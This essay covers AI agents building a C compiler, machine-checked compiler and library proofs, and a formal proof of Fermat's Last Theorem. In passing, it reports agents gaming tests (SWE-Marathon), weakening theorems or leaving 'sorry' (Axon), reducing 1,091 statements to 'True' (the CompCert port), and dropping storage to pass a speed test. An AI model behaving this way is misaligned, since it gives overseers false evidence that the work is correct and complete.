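Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* as a "capability benchmark", meant to find out what models can only just manage. Carlini asked for a compiler with no dependencies that was compatible with GCC, the other leading free compiler, and could build the Linux kernel for several kinds of processor. Carlini also specified an intermediate representation in which each name receives a value only once, as `t1` and `t2` do above, but left most of the design to the agents.

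Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own isolated environment without internet access. They shared a repository, a store of code that records every change. An agent claimed a job by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder of current tasks. If two agents claimed the same job, the repository software forced the later one to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its file. A script then started a fresh session. No agent directed the others. Most picked whatever looked like the next obvious problem, though a few had standing jobs such as merging duplicate code or criticizing the design.

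Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests whenever the agents made a new kind of mistake. He thinks the automatic check must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. The test program printed only a few lines at a time to avoid cluttering the model's working memory. It also had a quick mode that ran 1 or 10 per cent of the tests, because Claude can't tell time and would otherwise spend hours testing.

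In nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, the agents read 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They wrote about 1,400 tokens for each line of the finished compiler. Since a line of code takes perhaps a dozen, nearly all the writing must have gone into reasoning, commands and code that was later replaced.

### GCC as the answer key

For most of the project, the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different one. Once it passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile.

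The Linux kernel, which is the core of an operating system and unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, did not divide up this way. Building it is one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini got around this by using GCC, which already compiles Linux correctly. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the mixed kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the script switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again. Halving the number of possible files each time would narrow 200 files to one in eight rounds. Because the selections were random, agents could now work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

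### What the compiler could do

The finished compiler can build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles the databases PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a notoriously hard one from GCC.

Carlini also lists the compiler's limitations. An x86 PC starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs there. Claude's compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it hands this part to GCC. The agents had begun writing an assembler and a linker, but these still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. Even with all optimizations on, the compiler's output was less efficient than GCC's with all optimizations off.

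Carlini tried hard to remove these limits and mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that already worked. This is relevant to Hoare and Dijkstra's argument that whoever writes a correct program must understand why it works. A programmer who knew every condition the compiler's parts depended on would not keep violating them. To reduce the breakage, Carlini added an automatic check that rejected any change that broke existing code. Such a check can catch a violated condition even if no human or AI has stated that condition.

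Carlini had given the same task to every model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to write one that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project. The next version, Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler that could compile Linux.

### Outside tests

Lattner read the code and its history and judged it a "competent textbook implementation", the sort of thing a strong team of undergraduates might build. The first major commit already laid out the basic structure, and the rest follows established practice closely. "I see nothing novel in this implementation", Lattner wrote. Lattner thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C in general, which suggested that the compiler would do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite.

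Random testing can check that prediction. The 14 mistranslations in 101 programs mentioned earlier were found with Csmith, a tool from Regehr's research group that generates random C programs. Csmith doesn't compute what its programs should print, so testers compile each one with two compilers and compare the outputs. YARPGen, a tool from the same group, computes the correct output as it generates each program, and the compiler failed on 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

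Regehr tested the compiler with YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair. One of the programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. That number fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer, but the largest signed one is 2,147,483,647. Read as a signed integer, the same 32 bits represent −937,475,291. One fault that Codex repaired was in the optimizer, which wrongly assumed that unsigned numbers fit the signed range and so used a fast method for dividing them by a constant.

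After 11 repairs, Regehr ran about 200,000 new programs from each tool overnight and found no further mistranslation. This counts somewhat against Lattner's prediction. Regehr points out that the compiler could have been too specialized to its original tests for anyone to repair it for C in general, and it wasn't. But he considers these bugs surface-level, the kind a person makes by not reading the C standard carefully, and expects more bugs in the parts of C that the two tools never generate. A clean run of 200,000 programs doesn't prove a compiler correct, which is why some researchers build verified ones.

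A blog post, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), times 42 database operations in SQLite compiled with each compiler. The version built with Claude's compiler gave the right answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds for GCC with optimization turned off. One query accounts for nearly all of that time, taking 7,432 seconds against 0.047 with GCC. The other 41 operations together took roughly ten times as long as with GCC.

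The blog post attributes the slow query to a loop of about a billion steps, in which Claude's compiler keeps moving values between registers and memory. By the post's estimate, this makes each step perhaps 12 times slower, which cannot explain a 158,000-fold slowdown. The GCC version also could not have run a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. More likely, the two copies of SQLite ran the query by different methods. If so, Claude's compiler may have mistranslated something that affects the choice of method but not the answer, and a test that only compares answers would miss it.

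The same author also tried to build Linux 6.9 for x86. All 2,844 C files compiled without an error, but the linker reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. The author traced these errors to faulty entries the compiler had written for the linker. The two results may not conflict, because the compiler was still changing at the time and Carlini had relied on GCC's linker for the demonstration.

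Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is satire with real measurements. It covers the eight programs written purely in C from SPEC CPU2017, a standard benchmark suite for comparing processors. Switching from GCC to Claude's compiler reduced performance by over 70 per cent on average, and by just under 35 per cent in the best case. One program, a version of GCC, crashed consistently on an Arm processor.

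### Later systems

By August 2026, Huang, Liang and colleagues had used agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost Chinese model, to write a compiler in Rust (*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, 2026). After 123 hours it had 219,676 lines and had cost $44 in model fees, about 1/450 of the cost of Carlini's compiler. As in Carlini's project, people wrote the specification and chose the test suites.

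The new compiler passed all 220 cases in a public test suite for C. It handled 93 of 100 Csmith programs correctly, and the other seven timed out, as they did under Clang. Comparing this with 14 failures in 101 is unfair to Claude, because the agents used these same 100 programs to repair the compiler, whose first version had failed on 32 that Clang could handle. Regehr's clean runs, by contrast, used programs that Codex had never seen. Huang and colleagues also tested on smaller software, such as SQLite, and did not attempt Linux.

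Other projects have gone beyond Carlini's. In *TinyMonOS* (2026), AI wrote both an operating system and the compiler that builds it, so the build uses no outside compiler. According to Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026), Gregory Kurtzer, a co-founder of the Linux distribution CentOS, used Codex to produce a 139,000-line replacement for the Linux kernel in 11 days for about $8,000, and existing Linux programs run on it unchanged. Kurtzer decided the architecture, set the acceptance tests and helped interpret failures.

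*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned Carlini's project into a standard exercise with much stricter marking. An agent has at most ten hours to write a C compiler in Rust and can see about 780 of the tests. To pass, the compiler must match GCC's results on all 896 test programs, some of them hidden. One attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after passing 778 of 780 visible tests and scored zero. That is a higher pass rate than Carlini reported for his 16 agents after two weeks, though on different tests. Of the 70 failed attempts that Desai and colleagues classified, 30 ran out of time and 19 involved trying to game the tests.

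The newest models do better on similar work. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, runs ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch and hidden tests check the results. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 87.8 per cent of the tests on average. It passed at least 95 per cent on 127 programs but every test on only 38, so the last few errors are still hard to eliminate.

### Published examples and known answers

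Many people objected that Claude had already seen C compilers in its training data. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes several of them, including one who complained that Anthropic had spent $20,000 on code that was already there. Some observers found standard files in the project that closely resemble existing ones. Lattner says that Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, into Rust. He doesn't hold this against it, because he learned from GCC himself while building Clang.

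Carlini replies that the agents had no internet access during the work and that the compiler uses only Rust's standard library. The agents therefore couldn't download a compiler or call someone else's parser, but if the model was trained on GCC's source, they could still draw on what it learned.

Memory alone can't explain the result either. Earlier Claude models had presumably trained on the same well-known compilers, yet they could not build one that could compile a large project. Regehr thinks the published examples helped, but he also believes that many programmers could not write such a capable compiler in six months. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the models got better at turning familiar designs into a large program whose parts work together, and at continuing to repair it.

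The agents could also detect their mistakes. Each failing test pointed to a particular fault, and GCC could supply a correct translation of any file in doubt. A mathematician formalizing a published theorem similarly has a known result, a written argument to follow and a kernel that rejects mistakes. Someone trying to prove an open conjecture has no such argument and may not know whether the statement is true. Lattner makes the same point about software: "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist."

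Tests are also a weaker check than a kernel, because they cover only the cases that someone thought of. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, measures this weakness by comparing scores on visible and hidden tests. In its database task, the visible tests try each kind of query separately, and the hidden ones combine them. Desai and colleagues note that the gap between visible and hidden scores widens as programs get longer.

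In Carlini's project a person assembled the tests, a task agents still find difficult. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents received written descriptions of 165 applications and had to write a full set of tests for each. On average 88 per cent of their tests were valid, but the suites were too weak to check an implementation reliably. When the same agents wrote the applications, their programs passed up to 93 per cent of the reference tests.

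## Software with machine-checked proofs of correctness

Proving a compiler correct requires defining what the source language means, what the machine does and what counts as a correct translation. Even a toy compiler, which fits in about thirty lines of Lean, needs all three definitions.

### From sums to a stack machine

The toy language, a standard textbook example, has only numbers and addition.

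```lean
inductive Expr where
  | num (n : Nat)
  | add (a b : Expr)

def eval : Expr → Nat
  | .num n => n
  | .add a b => eval a + eval b
```

An `Expr` is either a number or the sum of two smaller expressions. The function `eval` computes its value and thereby defines the language's meaning.

The machine keeps its numbers in a stack, a pile from which it can take only the top items. Its two instructions are `push`, which puts a number on top, and `add`, which replaces the top two numbers with their sum.

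```lean
inductive Instr where
  | push (n : Nat)
  | add

def run : List Instr → List Nat → List Nat
  | [], stack => stack
  | .push n :: rest, stack => run rest (n :: stack)
  | .add :: rest, y :: x :: stack => run rest ((x + y) :: stack)
  | .add :: rest, stack => run rest stack
```

Here `n :: stack` is the stack with `n` placed on top. The last line covers an `add` that finds fewer than two numbers, which the machine skips. The compiler itself is the shortest part:

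```lean
def compile : Expr → List Instr
  | .num n => [Instr.push n]
  | .add a b => compile a ++ compile b ++ [Instr.add]
```

The code for a sum is the code for its left half, then the code for its right half, then `add`. For (2 + 3) + 4 the compiler produces `push 2`, `push 3`, `add`, `push 4`, `add`. The stack holds 2, then 3 and 2, then 5, then 4 and 5, and finally 9.

The theorem to prove is `run (compile e) [] = [eval e]`, meaning that running the compiled code on an empty stack leaves exactly the value of the expression. The obvious method is induction, which means proving the claim for a single number and then for a sum, assuming it holds for both halves. The number case is immediate, but the assumption is too weak to prove the sum case. For the right half `b`, it covers only running the code on an empty stack with nothing after it. When the machine reaches that code, the value of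 the left half `a` is already on the stack and an `add` is still to come.

The solution is to prove the stronger statement that, for any stack and any instructions that follow, the code for `e` has the same effect as pushing the value of `e` onto the stack.

```lean
theorem run_compile (e : Expr) (rest : List Instr) (stack : List Nat) :
    run (compile e ++ rest) stack = run rest (eval e :: stack) := by
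  induction e generalizing rest stack with
  | num n => rfl
  | add a b iha ihb =>
    simp only [compile, List.append_assoc]
    rw [iha, ihb]
    rfl
```

The two assumptions, `iha` and `ihb`, now hold for every stack and every continuation, so they apply in the middle of a program. The sum case goes through in three steps:

```
  run (compile a ++ compile b ++ [add] ++ rest) stack
= run (compile b ++ [add] ++ rest) (eval a :: stack)      by iha
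= run ([add] ++ rest) (eval b :: eval a :: stack)         by ihb
= run rest ((eval a + eval b) :: stack)                   by the definition of run
```

The last line is what the theorem requires, because `eval` of a sum is the sum of the values. The original claim is the special case in which both the stack and the rest of the program are empty. Lean can then attach it to the compiler:

```lean
theorem compile_correct (e : Expr) : run (compile e) [] = [eval e] := by
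  simpa [run] using run_compile e [] []

def verified (e : Expr) : { code : List Instr // run code [] = [eval e] } :=
  ⟨compile e, compile_correct e⟩
```

By the Curry–Howard correspondence, `verified` is a proof that every sum has correct code. Unlike the type of `refuseAll`, its type specifies what the output must do. Only choosing this stronger statement required an idea, and students of the subject learn it early.

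An easier way to inhabit the same type is to write a compiler that works out the sum itself and emits a single instruction, `push (eval e)`. Lean would accept `rfl` as the proof. This is a good compiler for sums without inputs, but it no longer works once the language has variables whose values are known only when the program runs. The theorem also does not cover real hardware. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but adding 2⁶³ to 2⁶³ in a 64-bit register gives 0.

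### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and proved correct in Rocq. Its proof has the same parts as the toy's, but each is far bigger. The definition of C has to cover pointers, loops, function calls and memory that the program keeps overwriting, and the target machine is a real processor. The compiler passes each program through a series of intermediate representations, each with its own definition of how programs run. Each pass has a proof that its output behaves as its input did, and these proofs combine into one.

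*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the combined theorem. For every source program p and every assembly program a, if the compiler successfully compiles p to a, then every observable behaviour of a matches a behaviour that C allows for p. The theorem does not cover what a does after p reaches an operation that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

CompCert's correctness theorem has the same form as the type `Correct` from the discussion of specifications, and the same loophole, since a version of CompCert that rejected every program would satisfy it. Its users know from running it that CompCert accepts real programs.

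The theorem starts from a typed syntax tree, so it also doesn't cover all the work of turning C text into that tree. It ends at a data structure for assembly code, so it doesn't cover printing, assembling or linking. Anyone relying on CompCert also has to trust Rocq's kernel, the definitions of C and of the processor, and the tools that turn the Rocq source into a runnable program. On PowerPC processors, the compiled code reaches about 90 per cent of the performance of GCC 4 at its first optimization level, according to CompCert's website.

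The first verified version of CompCert ran to 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years over five years. The part of the current version that Wang and colleagues worked on has 149,038 lines. Effort on this scale has been worthwhile mainly where a mistranslation could kill someone. In March 2026 the project announced that CompCert had qualified for a cockpit computer of the ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

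The 2011 random-testing study by Yang and colleagues gives independent evidence that CompCert's proof prevents bugs in the code it covers. In ordinary compilers, the random programs exposed many faults in the optimizers. In CompCert, they exposed faults in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes, according to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The testers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert.

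### Compilers that AI has proved correct

Carlini's agents wrote their C compiler in two weeks and tested it, but did not prove it correct. Several researchers have since had AI work on compilers that come with proofs of correctness.

The earliest of these results covers a single compiler pass. Zoe Paraskevopoulou works on CertiRocq, a verified compiler for functional languages. Some years earlier, she had abandoned a proof for one of its transformations because it was too slow to write by hand. The transformation names every intermediate result, like `t1` and `t2` in the C example. In February 2026 she asked Claude Opus 4.6 to adapt the published proof of a related transformation. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that Claude completed a proof of roughly 7,800 lines in about 96 hours, and that a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. Paraskevopoulou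 wrote no proof code but worked out the reasoning at a few points where Claude was stuck.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), the paper on the experiment, cites a 2025 study in which language models proved 38 per cent of a sample of theorems from a verified file system. The 2026 paper suggests that higher coverage is possible when a model has a closely related proof to use as a template.

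*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler that Claude Code wrote from scratch in Lean in 34 days, under supervision. Claude also wrote the definition of the source language, the model of the processor and all the proofs. Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT, did not read the verified code.

Axon's theorems close the loophole in CompCert's. One is that the source program can do anything the assembly code can do. Another is that the code generator always produces assembly when the source program is well formed.

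For each program, the optimizer produces a new version and a certificate, a record of why the new version is equivalent to the old. A small checker examines the certificate. Claude proved that the checker accepts only valid certificates, but did not prove the optimizer itself correct. If a bug makes an optimization's output wrong, the checker rejects it and the compiler falls back on code known to be correct. This is a sensible division of labour, and it let Claude avoid the harder theorems about optimization in general.

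Two of Rinard's observations bear on how far to trust such work. Claude sometimes tried to avoid a difficult proof by weakening the theorem's conclusion, adding an assumption or leaving a `sorry` with a justification. In addition, only a test caught a bug in which the compiler stored values in x18, a register that Apple's operating system reserves. The hardware model used in the proofs did not include the operating system's rules.

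Axon's source language is far smaller than C. In the largest project, by Wang and colleagues, one expert directed parallel agents for about six weeks to move CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean. The agents completed all 4,908 recorded proof obligations, and the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents, only three gave technical direction.

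A proof cannot simply be transcribed from one system to the other, because their logics differ. For example, CompCert describes a program that runs for ever by an infinite list of events. Lean's built-in mechanism for infinite objects covers propositions but not data of this kind, so the agents had to find another encoding. Still, Leroy's group had already designed the compiler, stated the theorems and worked out the strategy of the proofs.

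The port also went wrong in an instructive way. The agents translated definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. An audit of that first draft found 1,091 statements that the agents had reduced to `True`. In the toy compiler the equivalent would be this:

```lean
theorem compile_correct (e : Expr) : True := trivial
```

Lean accepts `True`, a proposition with a trivial proof, and the whole project built without errors. Other agents caught the problem by comparing the draft with the Rocq source, before anyone relied on it. After the repairs, Wang and colleagues ran the two compilers on more than 18,000 test programs and found identical intermediate code at all nine stages they compared. They have no formal proof that the two developments agree.

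So no compiler that AI has both designed and proved correct matches CompCert. The closest in scope is a translation of CompCert, and the most independently designed one compiles a small language. Proofs about small languages may also be easier than they seem. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) presents a tool that takes the definition of a compiler for a language new to the tool and proves the compiler correct without hints. It relies on e-graphs, a data structure for exploring many equivalent forms of an expression at once. When such an algorithm can complete a proof, an AI's success on the same proof is weak evidence of mathematical insight.

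### No crashes in 123 libraries

A compiler has an unusually clear specification, because the source program defines what the output should do. It's much less obvious what to prove about a library that decodes images or reads spreadsheets. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with the verification company Theorem, avoids the question by choosing a property nearly every program should have, the absence of crashes.

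The specifications came from fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and waiting for it to fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source libraries, whose maintainers write small entry points for the purpose. A typical one, with a made-up function `parse_document`, looks like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
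    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function with one string of bytes after another. It can't try them all, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs of just 16 bytes, and testing those at a million a second would take about 10²⁵ years.

Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned such entry points into theorems about programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. Each theorem states that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code). Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

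Proving a theorem about the compiled program makes it unnecessary to rewrite old C code in a language built for proofs or to trust the C compiler, because the theorem is about the instructions that the processor would execute.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, some 70 times the size of Mathlib. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site OpenNET, gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. Most of this must be bookkeeping about which addresses are safe to read and what each register holds. Loops are harder because a proof that covers 64 megabytes can't follow them round by round, so Claude needed an invariant for each loop, like the one for `largest`.

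The attempt to prove the libraries safe also turned up hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. If a program can crash, a proof that it can't will fail somewhere, often at a point that reveals the fault. One bug was an overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, where certain inputs made the program write beyond the memory it had set aside. Finding these bugs is strong evidence that the theorems were not vacuous, since a vacuous theorem could have been proved for the faulty code as well.

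The guarantee covers only the code that the chosen entry points reach, in a model of RISC-V and Linux. The model leaves out multithreaded programs, libraries loaded while a program is running, and hardware faults. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips, from different compiled files that the guarantee does not cover. A program can also avoid crashing and still give the wrong output, so an image decoder that always returned a black square would pass.

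In a smaller result from the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, the common compression library, conforms to the published standard for the format. In another, it generated an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the interpreter and standard Python. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the exceptions were known edge cases.

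Other groups soon extended the approach to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, an instruction set much harder to model than RISC-V. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind applied agents to the code behind the messaging app Signal on ARM processors. The agents proved properties of its encryption that matter far more to a user than the absence of crashes, such as that stealing today's keys does not expose yesterday's messages. Their proofs take up about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

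### A compression program in Lean

Kim Morrison's lean-zip has a specification that anyone can understand. It implements the zlib format in Lean, and ten AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. Its main theorem, in outline, is this:

```lean
theorem roundTrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem establishes that for any data under one gigabyte, at any compression setting, decompressing the compressed version succeeds and returns the original, whereas testing a million files would check only those files.

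The round-trip theorem doesn't guarantee that compression makes files smaller. It would hold even if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, so the reduction in size has to be measured with benchmarks.

For the fuzzing post mentioned earlier, its author removed the program's theorems and documentation, so that nothing revealed that the code was verified, and gave the rest to a Claude agent with bug-hunting tools. The agent ran about 105 million trials in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

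The first bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The code used the file size declared in an archive without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with a declared file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit register can hold, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reserves only 23 bytes and starts copying in data without enforcing that limit. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

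Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that trusting the kernel is enough to trust a proof. But a verified program also has to run, so its users depend on the runtime and the compiler too. The overflow didn't make `roundTrip` false, because the theorem is about Lean functions, not the C++ code that runs them.

### Where the difficulty moves

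In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that Claude had proposed 16 bug fixes after he asked it, in a couple of short prompts, to formalize one of the company's own software packages. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at Runtime Verification, a company that proves properties of software, welcomed the result but objected to the conclusion some readers drew from it. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and about which model of the program.

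One gap in such proofs lies between the formal description of a program and its code. When Claude reads a program in an ordinary language and describes it in Lean, the proof applies only to Claude's description, which may omit an error path. In the SysMoBench benchmark, Claude had to describe how the database Etcd keeps several computers in agreement. It returned what was essentially the appendix of the original paper on the method Etcd uses. The description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading AI models, the descriptions scored near 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the real program.

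The other gap lies between the specification and what people want. For a queue that several parts of a program use at once, someone has to decide whether memory can run out, and whether to prove that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program can block the others. A proof can be valid but establish the wrong property, and an agent under pressure to finish has a reason to pick an easier one. Rinard watched Claude do this, and mathematicians have the same problem when AI misstates their theorems. In a study of Verus, a tool for proving Rust code correct, specifications written by language models omitted assumptions about the inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. Other language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

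The objection applies to some of the results above more than others. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided the first gap by working on the compiled program, and they reduced the second by taking specifications from tests that maintainers had already written, but this limited them to proving a modest property. The Signal project proved much more but needed a human-guided agent to write its specifications. CompCert's theorem is strong and fairly short to state, but only because generations of people had worked out what C means before Leroy formalized it.

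Existing code can sometimes supply the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads a Rocq program and generates the theorem that any valid Lean translation must satisfy. An AI can't replace this theorem with `True`, because it doesn't write the statement. The method suits translation and rewriting, where an older program defines the correct behavior, but is less useful for software that does something new.

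De Moura accepts that the work shifts toward specifications, but disputes that proofs are mainly a burden. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes proofs as guardrails that let AI attempt optimizations an engineer would hesitate to make. Lorica had earlier described an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed the tests. A theorem requiring the database to return what its users had stored would have blocked it.

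Agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change, so nobody had to inspect the new code closely to know that it still returned the original data. In one benchmark, a Rust version took 5.77 seconds to compress 212 megabytes of files and lean-zip took 4.57, though other libraries were faster and lean-zip used more memory.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on compilers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to speed up the code that CompCert produces, once in the original Rocq and once in the Lean port, with the requirement that the correctness theorem still be proved. On a set of 29 small programs, running time fell by 11.7 per cent with the Lean version and 2.3 per cent with the Rocq version, measured against the original compiler. The agent completed 106 full variants in Lean and 40 in Rocq. There was only one attempt in each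 system, so the difference could be luck. Both attempts required proofs, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would have gone faster without a proof assistant.

In Rinard's account of Axon, searching for proofs took up the vast majority of the project's running time, and new features usually worked long before Claude could prove them correct. But when Rinard wanted a different rule for assigning values to registers, Claude wrote it and put it into use in several minutes. The change needed no new proof, because the verified checker would reject any incorrect translation the rule produced.

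## Fermat's Last Theorem formalized by Claude

Whoever verifies a compiler must first write down what C means. Fermat's Last Theorem needs no such groundwork, because anyone who knows what a power is can state it. No positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean, where ℕ is another way to write `Nat`:

```lean
theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
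    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by sorry
```

The sign ≠ is a negation, so under the Curry–Howard correspondence a proof of the theorem is a function. It takes the four numbers and a supposed proof that they solve the equation, and it returns a value of the empty type. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed the argument on paper more than 350 years after Fermat claimed the result. In August 2026 Claude replaced the `sorry` with a proof in 11 days.

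### The last of a hundred theorems

A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem mattered as a test because number theorists already accepted the theorem, the kernel could check the proof, and the only difficulty was supplying every step.

Fermat's Last Theorem became the standard example through *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a web page where the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk records which of 100 theorems each proof assistant has formalized. Somebody else chose the theorems in 1999, and Wiedijk calls the choice "rather arbitrary". The list includes the irrationality of the square root of 2 and the rule for divisibility by 3. John Harrison, who formalized many of the entries, thought that all but a few were no serious challenge "given a week or two". Even so, people have used the list to judge proof assistants, "rightly or wrongly", as Wheeler puts it on the website of another system, Metamath.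 By 2024 Fermat's Last Theorem was the only theorem on the list that had not been formalized, and the Lean website described it as a significant benchmark for the whole technology.

The other 99 theorems gave little idea of how much work formalizing Fermat would take. The Kepler conjecture, which isn't on the list, was a better guide. Its formal proof took 20 work-years, spread over 2003 to 2014, according to Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London received £1 million to work on Fermat for five years from 2024, and promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. Buzzard (2026) recounts in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that he and several collaborators spent most of 2025 proving a result known since the 1960s, that a certain space of automorphic forms (a kind of highly symmetric function)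 has finite dimension.

By then AI had begun to take over this work. Hales dates the change from September 2025, when the startup Math, Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread, with people helping whenever its AI got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering much of a standard textbook, after two weeks' work. In March Math, Inc. formalized the proof that a particular arrangement of spheres in 24 dimensions is the densest possible. The AI received only the published paper, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. A week or so earlier the company had finished the 8-dimensional case before a human team that had worked on it for two years and had set aside part of it for a student's thesis. In May a group at Meta formalized a large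 part of 26 textbooks in its ATLAS project.

### Theorems that use unproved theorems

Anthropic's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Work from these attempts makes up about 7 per cent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a formalization platform built by the Columbia University group of Tianyi Peng, who is also a researcher at Anthropic.

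*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a large proof among agents by storing each statement separately from its proof. Nobody can edit a statement once an agent has posted it, and other proofs may rely on it before anyone has proved it. The paper describes two problems with the more obvious approach, in which agents share a set of files and replace each `sorry` with a proof. When one file changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents who edit connected files get in each other's way.

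Suppose, for instance, that the case of exponent 4 is still open, and an agent wants the case of exponent 12:

```lean
theorem flt_four (a b c : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ 4 + b ^ 4 ≠ c ^ 4 := by sorry

theorem flt_twelve (a b c : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ 12 + b ^ 12 ≠ c ^ 12 := fun h =>
  flt_four (a ^ 3) (b ^ 3) (c ^ 3)
    (pow_pos ha 3) (pow_pos hb 3) (pow_pos hc 3)
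    (by rw [← pow_mul, ← pow_mul, ← pow_mul]; exact h)
```

Since a¹² is (a³)⁴, a solution for exponent 12 would give one for exponent 4, and `flt_four` rules that out. Lean needs only the type of `flt_four` to check `flt_twelve`, just as a Rust programmer can call a function whose body is still `todo!()`. When somebody proves `flt_four`, `flt_twelve` is finished too. On the platform the two would be in separate files, so an agent could work on either without compiling the other.

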